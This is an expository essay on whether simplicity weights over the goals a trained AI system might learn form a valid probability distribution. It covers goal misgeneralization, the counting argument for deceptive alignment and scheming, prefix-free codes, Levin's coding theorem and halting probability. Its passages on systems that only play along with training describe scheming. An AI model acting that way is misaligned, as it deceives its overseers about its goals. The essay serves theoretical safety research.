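# When simplicity weights on learned goals do not form a probability distribution

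## What it means to put a prior on the goals a system might learn

Developers of a machine-learning system choose an objective, such as a score in a game, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until the system scores well. The resulting system may pursue a goal, and that goal may differ from the objective. Some AI safety researchers try to predict which goals are likely by giving every possible goal a weight that shrinks as its description gets longer. They then use the weights to compare one class of goals with another, typically goals that would make a system dangerous with goals that would not. These weights do not always behave like probabilities. Their total can be infinite or fall short of one, or no algorithm may be able to compute it.

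### Learned goals

A learned goal is what a trained system pursues, which may differ from what its training rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with an imaginary agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent could head for either.

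Much the same thing happened in an experiment described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put it in random places, agents ran competently to the end of the level and missed it, which suggests that they had learned "move right" rather than "move to the coin". Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as one way a model can come to have goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

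The failure became rarer as the coin appeared in random places more often during training, so training data do constrain the goal, but they need not determine it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in combinations that their training had not covered. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. These are toy mazes, but the agents' behaviour outside training was at least consistent enough to describe as pursuing something, which is some reason to call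 what they learned a "goal".

For larger systems the usual definition is looser. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as any pattern of computation that favours actions expected to lead to some result X. It uses this definition to predict behaviour, without claiming that any part of the system is structured like a motivation. The definition covers any behaviour, since even "in this situation, do this" qualifies. Hubinger and colleagues similarly observe that a bottle cap can be described as perfectly achieving the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The list of possible goals therefore has no obvious end, which becomes a problem when someone tries to add up the goals' weights.

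### The simplicity argument

When several goals fit the training data equally well, the data cannot choose between them. Yet the choice may matter a great deal, because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* puts it, identical behaviour in training can lead to "radically different outcomes" once the system is in use. People who want to predict the goal therefore turn to a prior, a weighting of the possibilities that does not depend on the evidence. The most common one rests on simplicity. In its general form the argument has three lines:

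1. Training favours simple solutions.
2. Class S of goals has simpler members than class N, or more of them.
3. So a trained system is likelier to have a goal from S than one from N.

Hubinger and colleagues gave an early version of this argument. Far more goals match the training objective only during training than match it everywhere. They argued that, because there are so many, several goals of the first kind will usually be simpler than any goal that matches everywhere.

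A goal's description length is the number of bits (0s and 1s) in the shortest program that expresses it in some fixed programming language. The language serves as what theorists call the reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. The usual simplicity weight is 2 to the power of minus the length, which is also the chance of producing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit goal weighs 1/1,024, and a 13-bit goal weighs 1/8,192, an eighth as much.

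Having simpler members and having more members can favor different classes of goals. Suppose that N contains a single goal of 10 bits and S contains 1,000 goals of 20 bits each. Comparing only the simplest member of each class puts N ahead by 1,024 to 1, while counting members puts S ahead by 1,000 to 1. The summed weights, 1/1,024 for N and 1,000/1,048,576 for S, are within 3% of each other. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses both methods, on the ground that under a simplicity prior the simplest member is a good stand-in for its class. (A 2024 essay on counting arguments disputes the talk's conclusion.) The simplest member often is a good stand-in, but in this example the simplest member of S has only a thousandth of the class's total weight.

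Description lengths also depend on the machine. Suppose "move right" takes 5 bits and "reach the coin" takes 8 on one machine, while on another, which has a built-in word for coins, they take 9 and 4. "Move right" then gets eight times the weight of "reach the coin" on the first machine, but only 1/32 of its weight on the second. Any universal machine can simulate any other given a suitable translation program, so changing machines never changes the length of a shortest description by more than a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for any given sequence of data, a suitable choice of two machines can make the ratio between the probabilities they give it "literally anything". Anyone making a simplicity argument has to name a machine, or show that the comparison comes out much the same on every reasonable one.

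### Two things that "simple" can mean

Another use of "simple" would leave the argument without content. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a town of a thousand people who are all equally likely to be the murderer. The probability that the murderer is a man is about one half, and the probability that the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog is much lower. Someone could call the first hypothesis simpler merely because establishing it takes one bit of evidence, which halves the possibilities. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity, and in this sense "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand".

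Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations deserve preference, is the claim that whatever is simpler by an independent measure is also more probable. This claim is substantive and might turn out to be false.

Any prior, by contrast, can be made a simplicity prior in the trivial sense. For any set of probabilities, there is a code that describes a goal of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and about ten bits for 1/1,000. Someone who believes that half of all trained systems will want to collect blue coins can therefore build a code that describes that goal in one bit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes that any prior can be presented as a simplicity bias. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) says the same of any preference built into a learning algorithm, and adds that it is harder to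 explain why the preference is a good one.

Carlsmith also notes that in any probability distribution over an infinite list of programs, at most 100 can have a probability of 1% or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. Long programs must therefore become improbable eventually, whatever anyone believes about training.

If "simpler" means "more probable beforehand", line 2 of the argument already contains line 3. The argument therefore needs a measure of simplicity that is fixed before anyone looks at the probabilities. One such measure is description length on a stated machine. Carlsmith mostly prefers the number of parameters a network uses to encode something, because parameters are a resource that training actually has to allocate.

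Line 1 then becomes a factual claim, and it has some support. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, counting the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to describe the data with the rule's help. On the paper's benchmark, networks began with simple shortcuts and moved to more complex features as the data grew, in the same order as an ideal compressor. Two goals that fit the training data equally well need the same number of bits for the data, so on this account only the bits needed to describe the goal would separate them.

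That experiment concerned features used for prediction, and it is uncertain whether the result extends to goals. Carlsmith observes that if networks favour simple functions because patterns in the real world tend to be simple, the explanation applies poorly to goals, since there is no "true goal" in the world for training to discover. Another reason for caution is that Brown and Young's agents generalized by shape more than by colour, and reversing the order of two training stages could change what they ended up preferring. Neither effect is easy to explain by description length.

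### What a weighting needs in order to be a probability distribution

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the standard rules of probability, which date from Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 work. No weight may be negative. The weight of a group of mutually exclusive possibilities must equal the sum of its members' weights, and in the standard theory this also applies to infinite sums when there are infinitely many possibilities. The total weight of all the possibilities must be exactly 1.

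Suppose that the CoinRun agent can have only three goals: "move right", with a 2-bit description, and "reach the coin" and "reach the nearest wall", with 3 bits each. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. None is negative, and "move right or reach the coin" has weight 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, as the rules of probability require. But the three weights add up to only 1/2, not 1. Dividing each by 1/2, a step called normalization, gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which form a probability distribution.

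For a short list of goals, normalization always works so long as some goal has a positive weight. Endless lists, and lists of programs that may or may not produce a goal, can break the rules in three ways:

- **The total passes every bound.** Let every string of bits describe a different goal. Two 1-bit strings weigh 1/2 each, four 2-bit strings 1/4 each, eight 3-bit strings 1/8 each, and the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …
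- **The total falls short of 1.** The programs 00, 01, 10 and 11 weigh 1/4 each, but 11 runs for ever without producing a goal, so the goals weigh 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4.
- **The total is a definite number that no algorithm can compute.** Number all programs, give program k the weight 1/2ᵏ, and count only the programs that eventually halt. If programs 1 and 3 halt and program 2 does not, the total begins 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 + …

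The last total exists and lies between 0 and 1. Its k-th binary digit is 1 if program k halts and 0 if it does not. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts, so no algorithm can produce the digits. Dividing each weight by 3/4 corrects the shortfall in the middle case. A shortfall is harder to handle in semimeasures, which are weightings over growing sequences that can lose some weight at every step.

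### Absolute claims and ratio arguments

"S has probability 0.9" is an absolute claim, while "S is nine times as heavy as N" is a claim about a ratio. If S and N cover every possible goal and the weights can be normalized, each claim follows from the other. Otherwise, one can be true without the other. For example, if S has a weight of 9, N has a weight of 1, and all remaining goals have a total weight of 10, then S has probability 0.45 and N has probability 0.05. S is still nine times as heavy as N, which is all that a ratio argument uses.

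This seems to make the total irrelevant. Let w(S) and w(N) be the weights of the two classes and divide both by the same constant c:

(w(S) / c) ÷ (w(N) / c) = w(S) / w(N)

Dividing two weights by the same total doesn't change their ratio. If S weighs 0.36 and N weighs 0.04, dividing both by a total of 0.5 gives 0.72 and 0.08, and the ratio is still nine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule that the total must be 1 as largely a matter of convention. The total could just as well be 100, with the weights given as percentages.

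Ratios are also enough for updating on evidence. By Bayes' rule, the ratio after seeing how a system behaved in training equals the ratio before, multiplied by how many times more probable that behaviour is under S than under N. If the behaviour is equally probable under both, the multiplier is 1 and the ratio stays at nine. The calculation doesn't require the overall probability of the behaviour.

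Cancellation also lets people put a prior on goals alone, even though training produces an entire network. In the talk, Hubinger divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal, and assumes that every capable model needs much the same picture and procedure. If so, the bits needed to specify those two parts shrink every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are compared. Carlsmith doubts the assumption, because a system that only plays along with its training has to reason about when to play along, and this might take extra machinery. If the models in S needed just 5 more bits for that machinery, the weight of S would shrink by a factor of 32, and a ratio of 9 would fall to about 0.28.

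The defence of ratio arguments depends on a single constant that applies to both classes. When the total weight is infinite, no such constant exists, and if S and N each have infinite weight, the ratio between them is undefined. A repair may also rescale some goals more than others. For example, dividing 0.36 by 0.9 and 0.04 by 0.3 reduces their ratio from nine to three. A ratio can also be well defined even though no algorithm can compute it, in which case it is unclear what would justify saying that it is nine. Whether a ratio argument is safe therefore depends on which goals are on the list, how the weights fail, and how they are repaired.

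## Choosing the set of goals and checking that the weights add up

The first step in a simplicity argument is to check that the weights on its goals have a finite total, because otherwise they can't be normalized. Whether the total is finite depends on which strings count as descriptions and on what counts as one goal rather than two, so both have to be settled before any comparison.

### When every string is a description

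The total weight is infinite if every string of bits describes a different goal and an n-bit goal weighs 1/2ⁿ. The 2ⁿ strings of each length n have a combined weight of 1, so all strings of 1 to 100 bits together weigh 100, and all strings of 1 to 1,000 bits weigh 1,000.

This weighting hardly favours simplicity. Each goal weighs half as much as a goal one bit shorter, but there are twice as many goals at the longer length, so the total weight at each length is the same. Cutting off the list at 100 bits and normalizing the weights gives goals of 20 bits or fewer a total probability of 20%, while a cutoff of 1,000 bits gives them 2%. The probability of short goals therefore depends almost entirely on the cutoff. The ratio between the weights of two particular goals doesn't depend on the cutoff, but without one, the ratio between two classes of goals is undefined if both have infinite weight.

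Weighting strings by the length of their shortest program, instead of their own length, still gives an infinite total if every string counts as a program. Gács points out in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that a program can consist of an instruction to copy the rest, followed by the string. The shortest program for a string is therefore at most a fixed number of bits, c, longer than the string. Each n-bit string weighs at least 1/2ⁿ⁺ᶜ, so the strings of each length together weigh at least 1/2ᶜ. If c is 10, the total reaches 1 by length 1,024 at the latest and keeps growing without limit.

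One fix is to make the weights shrink faster. Let an n-bit goal weigh 1/2^((1+e)n), where e is any number above 0. The strings of length n now together contribute 1/2^(en), and summing over all lengths gives 1/(2^e − 1). This total is finite for every such e, so the weights can be normalized. It is 1 for e = 1, about 13.9 for e = 0.1 and about 144 for e = 0.01.

However, nothing in the idea of simplicity fixes e, and changing it changes the ratios. Take the earlier example in which class N has a single 10-bit goal and class S has 1,000 goals of 20 bits each:

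| Weight of an n-bit goal | Total over all strings | Weight of N ÷ weight of S |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2ⁿ | infinite | 1.02 |
| 1/(2ⁿ × n(n+1)) | 1 | 3.9 |
| 1/2^(1.1n), or e = 0.1 | 13.9 | 2.0 |
| 1/4ⁿ, or e = 1 | 1 | 1,049 |

With the original weights, the classes are almost equal, but the steepest penalty favors N by more than a thousand to one. Adopting a steeper penalty only to get a finite total may therefore also change the conclusion.

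### Prefix-free codes and Kraft's inequality

The other cure keeps the weight 1/2ⁿ but restricts which strings count as descriptions. In a prefix-free code, no description is the beginning of another. Here is one for four goals in CoinRun:

- "move right": 0
- "reach the coin": 10
- "reach the nearest wall": 110
- "stand still": 111

The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. If the string 1 described a fifth goal, the total would be 3/2, and a machine that had just read a 1 could not determine whether the description was over.

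The total can never exceed 1 in a prefix-free code. This is Kraft's inequality. If the descriptions have lengths l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on, then

1/2^l₁ + 1/2^l₂ + 1/2^l₃ + … ≤ 1

Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix-free code with exactly those lengths.

Gács proves both halves by writing the numbers between 0 and 1 in binary and matching each description with the numbers whose digits begin with it. In the example, 0 covers the stretch from 0 to 1/2, 10 covers 1/2 to 3/4, 110 covers 3/4 to 7/8, and 111 covers the rest. A description of l bits covers a stretch of length 1/2ˡ. Two stretches overlap only if one description is the beginning of the other, which cannot happen in a prefix-free code, so the lengths of the stretches add up to at most 1. For the converse, Gács sorts the description lengths from shortest to longest and cuts stretches of the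 matching sizes, in that order, from the left end of the line from 0 to 1. Because the sizes never increase, each stretch is the one covered by some binary string of the right length, and that string is the next description.

This makes descriptions longer, because a program now has to show where it ends. One method in the lecture notes is to write a 0 after every bit except the last and a 1 after the last, so that 101 becomes 100011. This doubles every length, so an n-bit string weighs 1/4ⁿ, as in the last row of the table. A more compact method gives the length of the string first, in this doubled form, and then the string unaltered. The number 1,000 has ten binary digits, so a 1,000-bit string needs only 20 extra bits. The overhead is about 2 log₂ n bits, which divides the weight by roughly n², much as in the second row.

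The two fixes are closely related because a prefix-free code acts as a steeper penalty, and the code determines how steep. Choosing a reference machine with prefix-free programs therefore also sets the penalty. Every class of goals then has a finite weight, and the ratio of one class's weight to another's is defined whenever the second weight is above zero. The total may still be less than 1 because some programs never finish.

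### Levin's repair of Solomonoff's definition

Weighting outputs by program length goes back to Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which based the prior probability of a sequence on the inputs that make a universal machine produce it. Solomonoff warned in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003), Hutter credits Leonid Levin with fixing "a flaw" in the definition but does not say what the flaw was.

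It may have been the infinite total, which appears when every input that produces a sequence counts separately. Suppose that a machine prints the sequence x after reading a 5-bit program. Adding bits after the program doesn't change what the machine has already printed, so every longer input that starts with the program also produces a sequence that begins with x. There are 2ᵏ ways to add k bits, and each resulting input weighs 1/2⁵⁺ᵏ, so every value of k adds 1/32 to the total.

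The framework that Levin made precise around 1970 counts only minimal inputs. Sterkenburg defines an input as minimal for x if the machine prints x on reading it, but not on reading only a beginning of it. The minimal inputs for x form a prefix-free set, so by Kraft's inequality their weights add up to at most 1. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) finds Solomonoff's presentation insufficiently rigorous and credits Levin with making the link between input lengths and probabilities exact.

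That framework handles sequences that keep growing. For programs that print one finished output and halt, Gács credits the prefix-free version of description length to Levin and, independently, to Gregory Chaitin and Claus-Peter Schnorr. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* states the essential requirement that the machine have no symbol marking the end of its input. With such a symbol, every string could be a program, and no program would use any bits to show where it ended.

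### Goals that no program describes

A prefix-free code works for an endless list of goals, but some sets of goals are too large to list. Researchers often represent a goal as a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation, or state. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) allows these numbers to take any value from −1 to 1. Those values are uncountable, meaning that even an endless list would leave some out.

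If the weights on an uncountable set of goals have a finite sum, they cannot all be positive. Suppose the sum is 1. Then at most k goals can have a weight of 1/k or more, so at most two can have a weight of 1/2 or more. Every positive weight is at least 1/k for some k, so going through k = 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually lists every goal with a positive weight, and the goals that never appear on the list have weight zero.

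A simplicity prior gives positive weight to exactly those goals that some program describes. A program can compute a reward of 1/3 or 1/π, but almost all numbers between −1 and 1 have no such program. Hutter therefore defines general priors of this kind as weighted sums over a countable class, with weights that total at most 1. Limiting goals to those with programs is probably harmless, since a computer can hardly pursue a goal that no program expresses.

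The share of the space of reward functions that a class takes up cannot serve as its simplicity weight. If probability is spread evenly over a single reward between −1 and 1, so that each interval's probability is half its length, the numbers that programs can describe have total probability 0, whereas a simplicity prior gives them all the weight. Rounding every reward to two decimal places avoids this conflict by leaving only 201 possible values for each, but then the number of goals in each class depends on the rounding.

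### One goal with many descriptions

A goal may have more than one program. Suppose goal A has a single program of 10 bits and goal B has 64 programs of 14 bits each. Weighting each goal by its shortest program gives A 16 times the weight of B. Summing over all the programs instead gives B a weight of 64/16,384 = 1/256 and A a weight of 1/1,024, so B has four times the weight of A. Solomonoff's version used the sum. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, high probability goes to strings whose descriptions are "short and/or numerous".

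Levin's coding theorem limits how far apart the two methods can be. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program for an output x, and m(x) the summed weight of all its programs. On a universal machine with prefix-free programs,

1/2^K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ C/2^K(x)

where C is the same number for every output. The first half holds because the shortest program is one of the programs in the sum. The second half is more surprising, since it means that an output with enough long programs must also have a short one.

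Gács proves it by building that short program. The procedure runs all programs side by side and totals the weight found so far for each output. Whenever the total for x passes another power of two, such as 1/1,024 and later 1/512, the procedure cuts a new stretch half that size off the line from 0 to 1 and assigns it to x. The stretches for x add up to less than m(x), so there is room on the line for every output. The strings that match these stretches form a new prefix-free code, in which x has a description of at most log₂(1/m(x)) + 4 bits. The universal machine can use this code once it has a fixed set of instructions for decoding it.

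For goal B, log₂(256) + 4 gives 12 bits. If the decoding instructions take 20 bits, the new program has 32 bits, which is longer than B's existing 14-bit programs. The theorem therefore allows the reversal between A and B. The theorem matters more when a goal has a huge number of programs. A goal with 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 200 bits has a summed weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰, so on the same machine it must have a program of at most 124 bits. The theorem also implies that the number of shortest programs for an output can't exceed a fixed limit, which is the same for every output.

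Counting only a goal's shortest program, instead of summing over all its programs, divides the goal's weight by a factor between 1 and C. The ratio between two goals' weights can therefore rise or fall by a factor of at most C. The same limit applies to two classes of goals if each class's weight includes the shortest program of every member. If C is 1,000, a goal or class with a million times the weight of another will still have more weight after the switch, but one with nine times the weight may not.

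The theorem covers different programs with the same output. Two reward functions written differently are different outputs, even if they express the same preferences. The theorem also concerns finished outputs. For sequences that keep growing, Sterkenburg notes that the sum and the shortest description do not quite match, even up to a constant factor. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives an approximation based on the shortest program, with an error that can grow with the number of bits needed to state the sequence's length. The coding theorem therefore applies directly when a goal is treated as a finished text, but only the looser approximation is available for an endless stream of behaviour.

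### From policies to goals

Training acts on what a system does, so it may be easier to put probabilities on policies than on goals. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Suppose one policy has probability 0.6, and we want to divide this probability among the reward functions for which the policy is optimal.

Infinitely many reward functions fit the policy perfectly. As Mindermann and Armstrong note, multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. An agent that gets 1 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else acts just like one that gets 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 for reaching it. These reward functions cannot have equal shares of the 0.6. If each got 0.001, 601 of them would exceed the total, and any other positive share would fail in the same way. If each got 0, the shares would add up to 0. Giving each the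 full 0.6 because it fits the policy perfectly would make the total infinite.

One possible fix is to group equivalent reward functions and count each group as a single goal. Mindermann and Armstrong regard rescaling as unproblematic because it doesn't change the order of preferences. But grouping reward functions that differ only by rescaling may still leave infinitely many groups. Suppose the policy chooses action a over b and c. A reward of 1 for a, 0 for c and r for b fits this choice for any r between 0 and 1. Rescaling cannot turn r = 0.2 into r = 0.9, and agents with these two rewards would behave differently if offered a choice between b and an even chance of a or c. The first would gamble and the second would take b. Merging all the reward functions that fit the policy leaves one group with probability 0.6, but that group is equivalent to the policy itself and no longer predicts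 whether the agent would gamble.

Another solution is to divide the 0.6 in proportion to simplicity weights. Shares of 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and so on, each half the one before, add up to exactly 0.6. The individual shares depend on the reference machine, but this may not affect an argument about ratios. Suppose a second policy has the remaining 0.4. If every goal that fits the first policy is in S and every goal that fits the second is in N, S has 1.5 times the weight of N however each policy's probability is divided. The division matters when goals from both classes fit the same policy. If S gets two thirds of the 0.6 and N gets everything else, N has 1.5 times the weight of S. If S gets only one third, N has four times the weight of S.

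### Why simplicity does not single out the true goal

Splitting a policy's probability by simplicity among the goals that fit it gives the simplest goals the largest shares. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this does not pick out the true goal when the agent's competence is also unknown. They were asking how a machine could learn what people want from their behavior, but much of the argument applies to any agent. They divide the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. They assume the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly, and a pair (p, R) fits if p turns R into that policy.

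Without further assumptions any reward function fits, since there is a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the observed policy. Researchers usually escape results of this kind by preferring simple hypotheses. Here that doesn't work, because the simplest pairs that fit include some absurd ones:

- a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed policy, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
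- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

In any fitting pair, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair needs only the policy and a little extra code. Suppose the simplest fitting pair takes 1,000 bits and the extra code takes 20. Each absurd pair then takes at most 1,020 bits. If the true pair takes 1,200 bits, each absurd pair has at least 2¹⁸⁰ times the weight of the true pair.

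The goal can be reversed in a similar way. If R is replaced with its negative, and p with a planner that changes the sign of its reward function before doing what p does, the two sign changes cancel and the policy stays the same. If these changes add 5 bits to the description, the weights of the true pair and its opposite differ by a factor of at most 32. More observations cannot distinguish the two pairs, because both predict the same actions.

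These results hold for programming languages in which basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the highest reward, are short. In a language built so that the single bit 0 stands for the true pair, the true pair would be the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with mostly qualitative arguments. An accurate account of a person would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

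For trained systems, which goals fit a policy depends heavily on the planner. Hubinger's talk assumed that all capable models share much the same planning procedure. If that procedure is competent, the reversed goal no longer fits, because a competent planner with the opposite goal would act differently. The preference for simplicity could not exclude the reversed goal. But a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does still fits, since following the policy is the best way to earn it. A program for this reward function can work out the policy from the true goal and the shared planner, then check each action against it. If the extra code takes 10 bits, this reward function has at least 1/1,024 of the true goal's weight, and more if the policy is easier to describe directly.

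## Finding the weight lost to programs that never finish

A prefix-free code keeps the total weight of all goals from exceeding 1, but the total can still fall short. Suppose a machine has four programs:

- 0 prints goal A
- 10 prints goal B
- 110 prints goal C
- 111 runs forever and prints nothing

The programs have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The goals' weights add up to only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, because the last program's 1/8 goes to no goal. Goal A still has twice the weight of B and four times the weight of C. Whether an argument about goals can ignore the missing 1/8 depends on where the loss occurs and what it represents.

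### Goals as finished texts

A goal can be specified as a finite text, such as the source code of a reward function. The summed weight m(x) from the coding theorem suits goals specified this way. It is the probability that a universal machine with prefix-free programs, given fair coin flips as input, prints the text x and halts.

The sum of m(x) over all texts is the chance that the machine halts, called the halting probability and written Ω (Omega). For the machine above, which is too simple to be universal, the sum is 7/8.

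The halting probability Ω is the probability that a machine halts when it reads coin flips as its program, one at a time as needed. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) shows that no infinite discrete measure on programs makes Ω the probability that a randomly chosen program halts.

Ω is below 1 on every universal machine. If a 20-bit translation program makes the machine imitate the four-program machine, then those 20 bits followed by 111 form a program that runs forever, which alone removes 1/2²³ from the total.

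### Goals as endless behaviour

A system's goal can also appear in how it rates situations. If we list all situations in a fixed order and write 1 for each one the goal favours and 0 for the others, we get an endless sequence of bits. Two programs that encode the same ratings differently print the same sequence, so their weights are summed, whereas two differently worded texts count as separate goals under m.

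The weighting for endless sequences is M, where M(x) is the chance that the output begins with x. The machine producing the output never erases what it has printed, and, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes, it need not halt after printing x. M(x) is the total weight of the minimal inputs for x, which are the inputs counted in Levin's framework.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses that a value of this kind is the probability of a string that begins with x, not of x on its own. M(0) therefore already includes M(00) and M(01). Adding up M over all strings would count the same output again at every length, and the sum would be infinite even though no weight exceeds 1. The right check compares each string with its two continuations. M is a semimeasure, so

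M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1)

and the difference between the two sides is the weight lost at x. Take a second machine, on which 0 prints 0000… forever, 10 prints 0101… forever, 110 prints 01 and then stalls, and 111 prints nothing:

| Output so far (x) | M(x) | M(x0) + M(x1) | Lost at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0 |
| 00 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

When programs print finished texts, the lost weight is a single total, but when they are meant to print endless sequences, each loss can be assigned to the string after which the output stopped. On a universal machine, some weight is lost at every string. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, state that M(x) is strictly greater than M(x0) + M(x1) for every x, because some programs halt or enter an infinite loop. If a 30-bit program prints x and then stalls,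 the loss at x is at least 1/2³⁰.

The two weightings can differ greatly on the same string. Suppose a 5-bit program prints zeros forever. Then M gives a string of n zeros a weight of at least 1/32, however large n is. The weights m gives these strings must add up to at most 1 over all n, so they tend to 0 as n grows. They shrink because a program that halts also has to specify where to stop. Lattimore and colleagues cite a general result that m(x)/M(x) tends to 0 as x runs through longer and longer prefixes of any infinite sequence. An argument that weighs one class of goals with m and another with M would therefore favour the class weighed with M merely because of the choice of weighting.

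### Why nobody can remove the stalling programs in advance

Deleting 111 works on the four-program machine, but no algorithm can find all the programs to delete on a universal machine. It would have to decide whether each program ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible in general. For example, suppose a program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and prints goal A if it finds one. This program runs forever, and should be deleted, only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

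Starting from a list of programs that never stall does not help either, because no algorithm can list exactly those programs. Suppose one could. We could then define a new goal that rates situation 1 the opposite way from program 1, situation 2 the opposite way from program 2, and so on. An algorithm can compute these ratings without stalling, so the list should include a program for the new goal. But the goal differs from every listed program in at least one situation, so the list is incomplete. Sterkenburg gives this diagonal argument for functions on whole numbers, and presents the Solomonoff–Levin approach as an attempt to escape it by allowing programs that may stall.

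People can still choose a language in which every program finishes, such as one where each loop has a preset number of rounds. This avoids losing weight to programs that never finish, but it leaves out some goals that a computer could pursue. A time limit has a similar drawback, because it removes slow programs along with ones that never finish. Either choice may be reasonable, but it changes which goals are in S and N, so the comparison has to start again.

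An argument from Gács implies that even a cleverly designed universal machine cannot avoid this loss. If the total of m were exactly 1, an algorithm could run all programs in parallel until the texts printed so far had a total weight above 0.999. No text's weight could then rise by more than 0.001. Running the programs for longer would determine every weight to any desired accuracy. No algorithm can compute m to arbitrary accuracy, so the total must be less than 1.

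### Lost weight as a chance of death

Taken literally, a program that stalls produces a sequence that ends there. Wyeth and Hutter (*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) attribute the missing weight to such endings for an agent whose interaction with its environment may terminate. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2016) had already worked out the consequences for AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its environment with a universal weighting and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

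At each step AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward. If the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is the chance that no observation arrives. The agent then has nothing to respond to and never acts again, which Martin and colleagues call death.

They prove that, for an agent choosing between actions, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. The proof adds an observation, "dead", to the environment and gives it the missing probability of 0.1. Once "dead" appears, it repeats forever with reward 0. The probabilities then add to 1, and every way of acting has the same expected reward as before.

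The implicit value of 0 for death can change what an agent does. Suppose an agent can either carry on earning 0.5 per step or take an action that is certain to kill it. Death is worth 0, so it carries on. If we subtract 1 from every reward, carrying on earns −0.5 per step but death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. With ordinary probabilities, subtracting the same amount from every reward in an endless interaction would not change what the agent does. Treating lost weight as an ending therefore means assuming how good or bad that ending is.

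Survival also changes what the agent believes. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in that one includes a 10% risk of death at each step. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9, so even odds become about 1 to 194 after 50 steps. This happens even if the risky hypothesis is true, because the agent never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, in a computable environment with some risk of death, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step almost surely tends to 0 if it keeps surviving. AIXI may still expect to die from an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

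### Lost weight as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to read the lost weight as ignorance. A program that stops printing may simply make no further prediction, and someone can use its earlier predictions without believing that the world ends when the predictions do. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. The mathematics partly supports their doubt, because a short program that prints a history and then stalls guarantees a loss after that history, whether or not anything dangerous has just happened.

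Their extension theorem makes the literal reading exact. Take any weighting of beginnings that gives the empty string a weight of 1 and never gives a string's continuations more weight in total than the string itself. Exactly one ordinary probability distribution, over finite and endless sequences together, matches it, in the sense that the weight of x is the chance that the sequence begins with x. Each finite sequence gets the weight lost at that point. For the machine in the table, the distribution is:

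- 1/8 for no output at all
- 1/8 for 01 and then nothing
- 1/2 for 0000…
- 1/4 for 0101…

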